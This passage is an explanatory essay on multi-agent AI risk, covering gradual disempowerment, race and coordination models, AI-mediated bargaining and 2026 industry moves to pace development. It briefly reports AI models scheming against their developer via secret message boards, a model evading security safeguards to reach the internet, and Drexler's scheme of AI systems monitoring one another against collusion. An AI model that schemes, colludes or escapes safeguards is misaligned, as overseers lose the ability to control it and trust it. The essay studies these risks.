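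Another commenter asked about two AI systems that give 90% of their weight to human values and 10% to controlling resources. To use invented numbers, suppose each system can take a step that wins it 10 units of resources from the other and does people 1 unit of harm. If neither acts, both score 0. If only one acts, it scores 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.1, and the other scores 0.1 × (−10) − 0.9 × 1 = −1.9. If both act, the resource gains cancel out and people suffer 2 units of harm, so each scores −1.8. Each system scores higher by acting, whatever the other does, so both act and end up with −1.8 instead of 0.

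In this example, systems that give people nine times as much weight as resources still end up harming people. Christiano could fairly say that a properly aligned system would not give resources the remaining 10% of the weight. The commenter also doubted the example, arguing that an AI trying to do what its overseers would approve of would not play the game this way, and that a very capable one should be good at bargaining.

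Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, compared Critch's stories with a similar one by Christiano. He thought that each story required failures of both coordination and intent alignment, and that none would remain very plausible if people eliminated or greatly reduced either failure. Critch agreed. It follows that good enough alignment would prevent the disaster, but so would good enough coordination. Shah guessed that extra technical research would do more good on alignment than on coordination, though he thought a researcher's interest in the subject mattered more.

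Christiano did not claim that the market alone would deliver good enough alignment. He wrote that customers may be content with misaligned systems that please the board and pass the best available audits. Critch similarly expected firms to release AI once it was reliable enough to protect their competitive advantage, a standard that might fall well short of what would keep people safe in a world full of such systems. The two are closer on this point than the rest of their exchange suggests.

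### Asking the AI to arrange a truce

Even if the boards cannot agree, their AI systems might. Kosoy pointed out that people with aligned AI could ask it to design AI that cooperates. She added that uncooperative systems would have a reason to make themselves cooperative if they saw even a small chance of their peers doing the same.

The two-firm game shows why this could work. When both firms drop human review, each earns 2. Suppose firm A's agent adopts a policy of keeping review only when it can confirm that its rival has the same policy. If the rival does, both earn 3. If it doesn't, A drops review as before and still earns 2, so it loses nothing by trying. But a rival that fakes the policy would leave A with 1. Since A gains 1 from a genuine partner and loses 1 to a fake, the policy raises its expected earnings only if A is more likely to meet a genuine partner than to be fooled.

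Kosoy said that the question needed more research, and she did not think alignment removed every problem between systems. AI systems with different owners might still reach outcomes that are bad for all of them. Aligned AI might also have to compete with unaligned AI already in use, so making it safe could not reduce its capability much. She suspected that people would have to give aligned systems a significant head start.

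Carl Shulman, another researcher in the discussion, applied the argument to governments. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies, Japan and China made up about two-fifths of the world economy, and he thought AI and computing were even more concentrated. Such powers have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons than the threat of extinction, and they have avoided nuclear war with one another. If leaders had honest and very capable AI advisers, they would learn where the race was heading and would want to save their own lives. Shulman accepted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with such advice, though he thought they probably would not. He thought reasonably effective alignment would eliminate most of the risk.

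Critch responded that he saw at least a 10% chance of two or more cultures racing to the bottom this century until humanity died out, compared with at most about a 3% chance of a single system taking over the world. Another participant described a war in which each side's AI honestly but mistakenly recommends a threat of automatic retaliation as safe. Shulman answered that an AI powerful enough for leaders to trust with nuclear weapons should be able to forecast such a danger. His answer is persuasive for the very capable AI advisers he had in mind, but much less so for the years before they exist, when leaders could overrate systems that had done well at other tasks.

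### The same argument about gradual disempowerment

Alignment researchers returned to these arguments in 2025, after Kulveit and colleagues argued that people would lose influence as institutions stopped needing them. Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) says that the most convincing versions of this thesis are stories about either misaligned AI or a few people gaining power over everyone else. Davidson thought that all humans could lose power even if alignment were solved, but guessed that this was about ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He wrote these rough notes after a couple of days' work, so the factor of ten is only an impression.

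Much of Davidson's argument follows Christiano's. If human labour becomes worthless, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people, and AI can invest it for them. Davidson adds that gradual disempowerment would take years, during which millions of AI researchers, thinking more than a hundred times as fast as humans, could be working on alignment. If the systems were decently aligned at the start, they would probably soon be very well aligned. Critch doubted that this kind of self-correction was likely, and Davidson allows that it might fail, for example if alignment got harder as AI became more intelligent.

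A critic had complained that the paper by Kulveit and colleagues needed more concrete scenarios. Davidson asked how, concretely, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and the heads of the AI companies would lose power. Davidson argued that these leaders could get truthful AI if they wanted it, would learn what was coming, and are few enough to make a deal.

One of the paper's authors replied that people might knowingly accept a bad bargain: they would be rich and powerful for a hundred years, and then their AI would take over and do as it pleased. The more people accepted the bargain, the harder it would be for others to refuse and still keep up. An intent-aligned AI would carry it out if its owner insisted. This is a better counterexample than the automated chief executive because nobody in it is mistaken, but it requires powerful people to care very little about what happens afterward.

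Jan Kulveit objected that Davidson had not made clear what "aligned" meant. He agreed that AI would solve the problem if it did what all of humanity would want on reflection, but not if it did what its developer wanted and approved of. He expects governments and large companies to align their AI with the institution itself, and thinks the people nominally in charge often serve the institution more than they direct it. His example was the British tax authority, His Majesty's Revenue and Customs. Its medieval predecessors collected money that the king could spend, but today's king has almost no say in how the money is spent.

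The example is weaker than it first seems. As another commenter pointed out, English kings noticed that they were losing their powers. Parliament's side beheaded Charles I, and James II lost his throne after trying to defy Parliament. Later monarchs gave up powers partly because they knew what had happened to the earlier ones. That is closer to an open struggle than to a slow loss of control. The example does support Kulveit's narrower claim that somebody can keep a formal title for centuries after losing the power that went with it.

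### An AI representative for everyone

The most specific proposal is in Greenblatt (2025), *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*. The "intelligence curse" is the idea that governments and companies will stop investing in people once AI does the work. Greenblatt proposed that each person have an aligned AI representative as capable as anyone else's. It would invest the person's money as skilfully as rivals invested theirs, and give warning when shareholders were about to lose control of a company or when voters were about to lose control of a government. To make this possible, Greenblatt would require AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that other firms could compete to produce the version most loyal to its user.

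Several commenters on the post objected. One thought the help would come too late, since by the time AI was good enough to make up for a person's lack of skill and attention, it would also be good enough to take that person's job. Before then, large companies and governments would get more out of the same tools. The same critic asked what a representative could do for an unskilled worker who had nothing left to bargain with. Another asked whether the representatives would be equally capable. If a citizen had one old model and the government ran tens of thousands of copies of a much better one, the government could probably persuade the citizen's representative to agree with it.

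These objections are strong against the claim that representatives would protect everyone, but much weaker against the claim that they would keep some humans in charge. Greenblatt already doubted that all humans would lose power this way, and said that a small group might well end up with most of it. Representatives can help people use the wealth and votes they have but cannot replace any they have lost, so most people could lose any real influence without proving him wrong.

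In the discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one researcher argued that corrigibility would solve the problem. A corrigible system, in this sense, behaves like part of a larger agent and serves that agent's purposes instead of its own, somewhat as a prosthetic leg serves its wearer. The researcher admitted that nobody yet had a technical plan for building one. Even a perfectly corrigible system would help its owner compete, though, so corrigibility would not by itself stop owners from competing.

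### What remains in dispute

This argument assumes that people can align each system, and some researchers have become more hopeful about that. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he thought current methods would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. The article argues against this optimism and describes some of the biggest problems as far from solved. If the optimists are right, failures among well-aligned systems would make up a larger share of the remaining danger.

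Both sides now accept that an aligned AI can lose a race to an unaligned one. They disagree about whether alignment is a one-time burden on the AI's owners or a continuing one. A defender of the gradual disempowerment thesis imagined two teams of humans and AI in a contest that only the more powerful team survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same, but on condition that its humans stay in charge. The defender predicted that Team A would survive but its humans would lose control.

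Greenblatt replied that if alignment were solved, B's AI could pursue power just as A's does and consult its humans only about what to do with the power it gained, so B would have almost an even chance of winning. He then supposed that alignment was not solved and that B stopped for a month to work on it, with a 50% chance of success. If B was equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead before the delay, it would be anywhere from four months behind to two months ahead after it. B would still win the race a third of the time, and its humans would keep control in one case out of six.

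He thought B would suffer this loss only once. If every new generation of AI brought another such race, B's humans would have a 1 in 216 chance of keeping control through three races. The true loss could be anywhere between these cases, and nobody in the exchange had data on it.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who co-wrote the gradual disempowerment paper, accepts that aligned AI might be enough. He thinks the main uncertainty is whether collective problems get easier or harder to solve as everyone gets smarter together. In his example, several small states are in an arms race, and each has a very capable AI diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the arms race. Or the more sophisticated ones might rush to commit themselves to threats before the others could, while the weaker states refused a complicated power-sharing deal for fear that it would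 eventually leave them with nothing.

His other example is a population of monkeys with loyal human representatives. The monkeys live in a valuable forest beside a city where humans make all the important decisions. The representatives argue honestly for the monkeys, but they have less time to earn money than humans who work only for themselves, and they gradually become a small and powerless group. Taxes and rising land prices eventually force even the monkeys with investments to sell the forest, and rent then bankrupts them.

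Christiano's savings calculation suggests that the monkeys should do well, because their investments grow almost as fast as everyone else's and their needs are cheap. Duvenaud's story assumes that land prices rise faster than the monkeys' investments and that the city doesn't protect their right to stay. That right depends on whether the law still protects those who can no longer defend themselves. A loyal adviser can argue for this protection but can't guarantee it.

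## The view that many systems and working institutions keep people in charge

The monkeys in David Duvenaud's story lose their forest because no law protects their right to stay. A city with such a law, and courts willing to enforce it, could take in many clever newcomers without evicting anyone. People who hold the third view think laws and institutions can keep protecting people in this way, and some expect many rival AI systems to help. They hold the view for different reasons and would disagree about much else.

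### How quickly organisations change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They called AI "normal" to object to the habit of treating it as something like a separate species. They did not mean it was unimportant, since electricity and the internet both transformed the world.

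The history of electricity shows why the comparison is reassuring. Factory owners could buy electric motors in the 1880s, but American factories got most of the benefit only in the 1920s. At first, many owners simply replaced the steam engine with a motor. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory, which required new buildings and new skills. If AI follows the same course, a firm that buys a purchasing agent today will spend years reorganising around it, giving courts, insurers and regulators time to find out what goes wrong.

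Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend on how fast people and organisations change. They chart opinions about AI on two scales: how seriously a person takes AI's power to transform society, and how seriously that person takes the obstacles between a capable system and its effects. They place many heads of AI companies high on the first scale and low on the second, along with some of the industry's harshest critics, who put most of their effort into slowing AI's capabilities. People who defend existing professions and rules against any disruption are low on the first and high on the second. Kapoor and colleagues want more people to be high on both.

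Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years because of regulations and safety risks. Many people end the discussion there, but Kapoor and colleagues also ask whether trials could be made faster, for instance by doing some of the testing in computer simulations.

This question is sensible, but it shows that the same friction can be both a nuisance and a safeguard. A trial is slow partly because doctors are watching what happens to patients. Not all reforms that save time would preserve this monitoring, and a company racing its rivals to market may not care whether they do. Kapoor and colleagues want institutions to change a great deal, so they can't also count on the old delays to protect people. They rely instead on a range of defences, of which aligning AI is only one. They consider resilience, a society's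 ability to absorb harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

Kapoor and colleagues also see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If the gap lasts, companies will still need people for the messy parts of running a business, and a group of firms that needs no humans will remain a distant prospect. But the test used models from mid-2026, and Kapoor and colleagues intend to repeat it as models improve.

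In Andrew Critch's stories, however, automated firms stop using human-run banks because the banks are too slow. Competitors would like to remove any step where people slow them down, so such steps may delay the loss of human control without preventing it. Adopting AI agents also requires no new buildings, and many owners already let a new agent start spending within minutes, though giving an agent some money is much easier than reorganising a company.

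The reply assumes that removing the bottleneck is profitable, but sometimes it isn't. In October 2023 a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi business the following year. Its rival Waymo kept its permits and expanded. In the two-firm game from earlier, this corresponds to a regulator reducing the lone dropper's payoff to less than 3. It was obvious whose car had dragged the pedestrian, but if forty purchasing agents together push up the price of oats, it is much less clear whom a regulator should penalize.

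### Whether people would fight back

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, makes a different complaint about the slow scenarios, that nobody in them resists. He argues that the gradual disempowerment thesis of Jan Kulveit and co-authors leaves out how societies usually respond to disruptive technology, in which people interpret what is happening to them, organise, and come into conflict with those who benefit. In his reading, the only feedback loops in such scenarios make matters worse.

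His historical cases include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of the 1830s, in which farm labourers destroyed threshing machines. His recent cases include the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on the use of AI. He notes that the workers AI displaces are often highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than weavers were.

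Jedlička coins the term "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectation of very powerful AI changes politics enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before the technology arrives. If enough people expect AI to disempower humans, their political response could therefore prevent it.

Kulveit and colleagues argued that strikes and uprisings would lose their force once employers and armies no longer needed people, so it isn't entirely fair to say they left out resistance. Jedlička does little to answer this argument.

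His criticism is much stronger for the years before that point. Workers have the most power while employers still need them, and people who see their influence slipping have good reason to use what remains. Kulveit and colleagues explain why people would be weak at the end of the process more fully than why they would fail to act near the beginning.

The history gives some support to both sides. The British government sent thousands of troops against the Luddites, Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the looms spread anyway. But Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé, the historians whom Jedlička cites on both movements, judged that the Swing rioters, who were farm labourers, did hold back the threshing machine. So resistance can work, at least for a while and against a physical machine kept in one place.

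Some of the social forces on Jedlička's list would make a loss of control more likely. One is lock-in, in which early choices become too expensive to undo. The United States had more than twenty incompatible railway gauges before the Civil War and later settled on one standard, which would then have been expensive to change. Another is loyalty. People whose jobs depend on the AI industry could become a powerful bloc defending it, and so could people who have grown attached to AI companions.

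He also expects the United States, the European Union and China to adopt AI at different speeds because their institutions differ, which makes a single worldwide decline less likely. That helps only if the slower regions can stay slow, which they fail to do in one version of Critch's story.

Jedlička acknowledges that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupts it, and that a government that suppresses a revolt might emerge stronger. His paper gives good reason to doubt that human control would decline smoothly, but it could still decline.

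### What Coase argued

Revolts are a wasteful way to settle a conflict. A more hopeful argument starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that people could settle many conflicts privately if bargaining took little enough time, money and effort.

Suppose the snack maker from the earlier example sends a lorry past a guesthouse at four every morning. The early start saves the snack maker $60 a day compared with leaving at eight. The noise costs the guesthouse $100 a day in refunds.

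If the law allows the early lorry, the guesthouse can offer the snack maker $80 a day to wait until eight. The snack maker gives up $60 and receives $80, while the guesthouse pays $80 and saves $100, so each is $20 better off. If the law instead gives the guesthouse a right to quiet, the snack maker would have to offer at least $100 for an early start that is worth only $60 to it, so it makes no offer. The lorry leaves at eight in both cases, and the law affects only whether the guesthouse pays for it.

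Coase did not think the real world worked this smoothly. Somebody has to find out who is affected, negotiate with them, and make sure they keep their word. Economists call the costs of doing this transaction costs. If they came to $50 a day, they would exceed the $40 the two firms could gain from a deal, and the lorry would go on waking the guests. With thousands of affected people, the costs are usually far higher, which is one reason governments make rules about noise and pollution.

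In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Séb Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that AI agents could nearly eliminate the costs of bargaining. He imagines that everyone has an agent that knows, for example, that its owner has a child with asthma. The agent announces a high price for driving a diesel lorry down the owner's street. The lorry's agent either pays the residents or takes another route, while a neighbour in labour drives through free. If a factory wants to emit more fumes, the agents of 10,000 residents can form a coalition almost at once and name a single price.

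Krier's examples are mostly about neighbours, but the reasoning extends to the two firms that dropped human review. If their agents could cheaply negotiate a binding agreement to keep it, and check that each side was complying, the firms could escape their trap without a new regulator. Bargaining could therefore remedy coordination failure as well as settle disputes about lorries.

A group of economists including Peyman Shahidi and John Horton were more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?* (2025). They agreed that agents would make it easier to search, communicate and write contracts, but they also expected agents to create new problems, including congestion and prices designed to confuse. They left the overall effect as an open question. One of Krier's readers gave job applications as an example of congestion. AI has made tailored applications trivial to send, so employers receive far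 more of them, and the effort of writing one is no longer a sign that the applicant wants the job.

### Whom a cheap bargain leaves out

People can still lie about what they want when communication is easy. Krier describes a developer who wants to put up an ugly building and must find a price that every homeowner nearby will accept. To stop anyone from demanding a fortune, the homeowners form a club. Each privately enters the lowest sum they would take, and software makes the developer a single offer that pays every homeowner the same amount. Krier says exaggerating would be pointless, because it can prevent the deal and doesn't increase anyone's payment.

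An example suggests he is too optimistic. Suppose three owners would accept $10,000, $12,000 and $20,000. If all must agree and all get the same price, the price has to be $20,000 each, or $60,000 in total. The third owner suspects the developer would pay up to $90,000, so he enters $28,000 instead. The total rises to $84,000, the developer pays, and the third owner gains $8,000 by lying. Any owner might turn out to have the highest price, so all of them have some reason to exaggerate, and if they exaggerate enough, the deal collapses.

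Krier's second safeguard is a tax on whatever price a person claims. This would discourage exaggeration, but it would also fall on an owner who honestly doesn't want to leave. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone must consent and each person alone knows what they would accept, the chance of reaching even a worthwhile deal can shrink towards zero as the group grows, even if they can talk freely. Barry, Hatfield and Kominers, in *Coasean Keep-away*, show that what they call voluntary transaction costs can be high even when there are few parties and nothing prevents them from communicating.

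Some people would also have better agents than others. Krier proposes that governments give poorer citizens vouchers for a basic agent, much as they pay for public defenders, and he points out that a billionaire's phone works no better than anyone else's. But a negotiation, unlike a phone call, often has a loser, so it matters how good each side's agent is compared with the other's. In Anthropic's trading experiment, people with the stronger model got better prices, and those with the weaker model did not notice. Someone with a voucher for a basic agent would be in much the same position as the people with the weaker model.

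Bargains depend on money as well as skill. Krier acknowledges that a poor farmer might sell a factory the right to pollute simply because he needs cash now. Krier therefore thinks democratic politics should decide who starts with which rights, and he wants some community decisions to give everyone an equal vote regardless of wealth.

The hardest cases are bargains that harm people outside them. Two petrol stations that agree to raise their prices both gain at drivers' expense. If agents can negotiate a truce over human review for pennies, they can form a cartel just as cheaply. Krier would have drivers' agents form their own coalition, which might work if those agents learned about the deal.

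In copyright licensing, AI agents could help individual authors, but they could also fail to coordinate. By April 2026, AI companies had made about 280 licensing deals with copyright owners, according to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (Jurcys and Fenwick, 2026). News Corp's deal with OpenAI was reportedly worth more than $250 million. A novelist with two books in print has no such deal, because negotiating one would cost more than it earned. Paulius Jurcys and Mark Fenwick, both lawyers, propose that AI agents acting for authors negotiate access, credit and payment with the agents of those who want to use the work. They expect the resulting market to suffer from miscoordination, conflict and collusion, the same three failures that worry researchers on multi-agent risk, and they conclude that legal and other institutions need to supervise it.

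Krier would not object to that. In his scheme the state is a "framework guarantor" that still enforces contracts, defines basic rights, and forbids things that nobody should be able to buy, such as the means to cause a pandemic. He also raises the most serious difficulty, which is that nobody can enforce a contract against the state, so a government can promise to respect its citizens' rights and later break that promise.

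He answers that public records of prices and automated audits would make breaking the promise more politically damaging. That is true where politicians fear voters. But the gradual disempowerment thesis is that governments may have less and less reason to fear voters, and even a perfect record of a broken promise is of little use to people who can no longer punish those who broke it.

### The case against central control

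If the danger is a government that no longer needs its citizens, one response is to make sure that no government or company holds the most powerful AI alone. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, argued for this in *The AI Future Is for Everyone*, a July 2026 article for the *Wall Street Journal*. He rejected centralised control of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability. According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he called "who will have access to it" the defining question of the age.

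Zuckerberg gave the full argument in August in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that people want different and sometimes opposing things, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others', and no technical advance could make it benevolent to all. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win in court even when in the wrong. If everybody had one, he says, trials would be fairer than they are today. He makes the same argument about computer security, where a single superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but universal access would let everyone strengthen their defences.

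Meta offers personal AI agents and has released models that anyone can download, so the conclusion suits its business. But people without a company to promote have also worried about concentrated power. Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) warned in *How AI Fails Us* that the dominant vision of AI tends to concentrate power and decisions in an engineering elite. Experts in the survey described earlier gave concentration of power a slightly higher chance of causing a catastrophe than they gave competition. One reason to fear concentration more is that other powerful groups may be able to stop one that goes badly wrong, but nobody can stop the only powerful group.

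Zuckerberg's lawyer example proves less than he wants it to, because a fair trial between two equally brilliant lawyers depends on a judge who works for neither of them and applies rules that neither of them wrote. Serious Insights' *Mark Zuckerberg's AI Future* (2026), an analyst's reply, argues more generally that having several powerful actors is not enough to create checks and balances. People have to design them, and rivalry without them can equally well produce collusion or an arms race.

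Not everyone would have an equally good AI lawyer, either. Zuckerberg promises a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. The software writer Jeremy Daly objected, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, that whoever pays most wins an auction, and that planning weekend recipes and fighting a major lawsuit are very different uses of AI. A company with a thousand times a citizen's budget would get far more computing power.

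Zuckerberg makes an exception to dispersal for the police, the armed forces and others who defend against criminals. He says they must always have more power than the people they guard against, including more computing power and sometimes more advanced models. He also wants AI companies to give the government early versions of new models before training has finished. These ideas are reasonable, but they leave the state with the most power, so the protection again depends on whether citizens can control the state.

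The newsletter Platformer objected that he had turned safety into a question of who has AI, when the more basic question is whether anyone can control it. This is a fair criticism, because if the AI pursues aims of its own, giving everyone a copy spreads power among the copies rather than among people.

### Many systems watching one another

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in *Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion* (2022) that people could get useful work from very capable AI systems without trusting any of them individually. Some systems would propose plans and others would look for faults in them. The systems would differ in their training, knowledge and tasks, and would have few chances to communicate in private. A system that tried to deceive people would need the others' help and could not easily predict which of them would expose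 it.

As an invented example, suppose a plot needs twelve systems to keep quiet and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If their choices are independent, the chance that all twelve keep quiet is 0.9^12, or about 28%. With fifty systems, it is about 0.5%.

The argument depends on the twelve being independent. If they are copies of one model, they may all make the same choice, and the chance of silence rises back towards 90%. Companies have good commercial reasons to use whichever model is best, so somebody has to pay for real diversity. Platformer mentions recent revelations that OpenAI models schemed against the company for months on secret message boards. Drexler's argument does not cover groups like this, in which the models come from one developer.

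Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of such proposals, argued in 2022 that they would fail, even with different systems, once the systems could reason about one another's code well enough to coordinate. Nobody has such systems to test, so people still disagree about how hard coordination would be for a very intelligent machine. Drexler's scheme looks more promising for today's systems, provided that people choose systems that differ from one another and keep some as critics.

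But having more parties also makes an agreement harder to keep, just as it makes a plot harder to carry out. Suppose the twelve are now competing companies that have each promised to keep human review, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its promise. The chance that all of them do so is again 28%, compared with 81% for two companies. Dispersing AI more widely adds systems that can catch one another misbehaving, but it also adds competitors, any one of which can drop a safeguard and put pressure on the rest to do the same.

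How much this matters depends on the kind of danger. One hostile system is easier to stop if many others are watching for it, even if some people don't cooperate. Slowing a race requires everyone, or nearly everyone, to cooperate. A government that wants five companies to slow down can call their chief executives to a meeting, but it can't do that with everyone who has downloaded a model.

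## Can companies and states agree to slow down in time?

On 12 September 2026, the four biggest AI companies all endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). But they didn't simply slow down. As in the two-firm game, a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first, because holding back alone is the worst outcome for it.

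Talking helps, but the companies would still have to decide what counts as slow, find a way to check on one another, and bring in any competitor that could profit by staying out. They would have to do all of this before the race ended.

### More racers, less safety

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Several teams compete to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety takes time, so a team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

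In the model, as restated in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), every team gets 0 if there is a disaster. Otherwise, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when e = 0, but losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

In the harsh case where μ and e are both 1, suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that cuts its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about 0.01, and winning is worth s. The cut hurts the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n with n teams. So the expected gain is 0.01 × s, the expected loss is 0.01 × 1/n, and teams stop cutting when s = 1/n.

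Now suppose every team can see every other team's capability. The runner-up would take even a tiny chance of a safe win over losing, so it will cut its safety almost to zero if doing so would put it ahead. The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety level is no greater than its lead. Among n teams the average lead is 1/(n + 1), so the probability of disaster is n/(n + 1).

| Teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any capability | Chance of disaster if everyone knows all of them |
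|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 67% | 75% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% |

More teams usually mean more danger, as most people would guess. Armstrong and his co-authors were surprised to find that information can also increase the danger, because teams that know they are nearly level have a reason to gamble that uninformed teams lack.

These percentages depend heavily on the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. If enmity is only 0.5, two teams that know neither team's capability choose full safety and run no risk. The risk is 42% if both teams know both capabilities and 56% if each knows only its own, so more information isn't always worse. A higher μ also lowers the risk, because skill then counts for more than corner-cutting. A "windfall clause", a company's promise to share enormous AI profits widely, would reduce the danger by lowering enmity.

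The result about information is only limited evidence against companies sharing data on their progress, because the teams in this model play once and can't make agreements. They can use what they learn only to decide how recklessly to race. The model also doesn't cover an inspector who reports only whether a rival is keeping its safety promises (its s), and not how strong the rival is (its c).

### A disaster that frightens nobody

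In the model in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the prospect of a disaster never scares the racers into stopping, however big the disaster would be.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Company A can launch a system that is worth 10 to it but has a 10% chance of causing a disaster that does D in harm to everyone. If A waits, company B will launch a similar system with the same risk. Launching is therefore worth 10 − 0.1D to A, and waiting is worth −0.1D. A gains 10 by launching, however large D is, because the risk of disaster is the same either way.

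But the size of the disaster matters again once A's restraint has some effect on B. Suppose B would also wait half the time if A did. Waiting is then worth −0.05D to A, and A does better to wait whenever D is more than 200.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against trying to make one's own country the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most of what people can. It argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race, and that the prize may be smaller than supporters of racing think. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. I would not call either conclusion a prediction, because models of this kind can produce racing or restraint depending on what their builders assume about the other side.

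Who gets hurt also matters. *To regulate or not* (2019) models a race over many rounds in which a developer that ignores safety moves faster and saves money, but the risk falls on that developer alone. This fits a company whose product fails in front of its own customers much better than a company whose AI could harm everybody.

### How quickly cheating has to come to light

Real competitors face each other repeatedly, so they can punish a broken promise. Suppose the two firms have agreed to keep human review, and each round lasts a month. If one firm discovers that the other has cheated, it drops review too and never restores it. The cheating firm earns 4 a month for the k months before its rival finds out, and 2 a month after that. If neither firm cheats, each earns 3 a month.

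Let d be the probability, at the end of each month, that the race stays open for another. Weighting each month by the chance that the race lasts that long, honesty is worth 3/(1 − d) in total and cheating is worth (4 − 2d^k)/(1 − d). Restraint therefore pays only if 3 is at least 4 − 2d^k, which means that

d^k ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − 2) = 1/2.

| Chance the race stays open each month (d) | Average length of the race | Longest that cheating can stay hidden |
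|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 months | 13 months |
| 0.9 | 10 months | 6 months |
| 0.8 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 0.5 | 2 months | 1 month |

The faster progress is, the faster parties to an agreement need to verify that the others are keeping it. Inspectors who need six months to notice a breach are quick enough if the race is expected to last ten months, but too slow if it is expected to last five. If d is below 0.5, even a one-month delay is too long.

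The table is illustrative and doesn't give a real deadline. If the reward for cheating were 5 instead of 4, the six months would shrink to three. The calculation also assumes that the honest firm can retaliate once it discovers the cheating. In a race to automate AI research, a few hidden months might put the cheating firm too far ahead for anyone to punish. But real cheats can also face fines and lawsuits on top of a rival's retaliation, and either would give the inspectors more time.

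### What the companies did in 2026

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration".

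*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) describes a letter in which the staff asked only that the option to slow down exist later. They did not call for a stop. Anthropic and OpenAI both officially endorsed the letter.

John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that the industry might need ways to coordinate. Common knowledge means everybody knows something and knows that the others know it. If firms will keep a safeguard whenever they expect their rivals to do the same, common knowledge may be all they need. It isn't enough in the original two-firm game, because each firm does better by cheating when its rival is careful. Schulman also wanted the companies to start designing coordination mechanisms without waiting for the government.

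In September, Amodei proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He thought an extra year or two of alignment work before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

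Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step straight away, since a company can take it alone. The second step requires cooperation from Anthropic's competitors, and parts of it require the government's help because of competition law.

OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models that month after an internal model got around security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026). It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026).

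That is restraint by one firm without any agreement, which the original two-firm game predicts shouldn't happen. The most likely explanation is that the payoffs differed from those in the game. A company that sells a deceptive model risks losing customers and damaging its reputation, so releasing the model may have been the worse choice whatever Anthropic or Google did. OpenAI released a successor in November, and keeping a model off the market doesn't by itself slow the research behind the next one.

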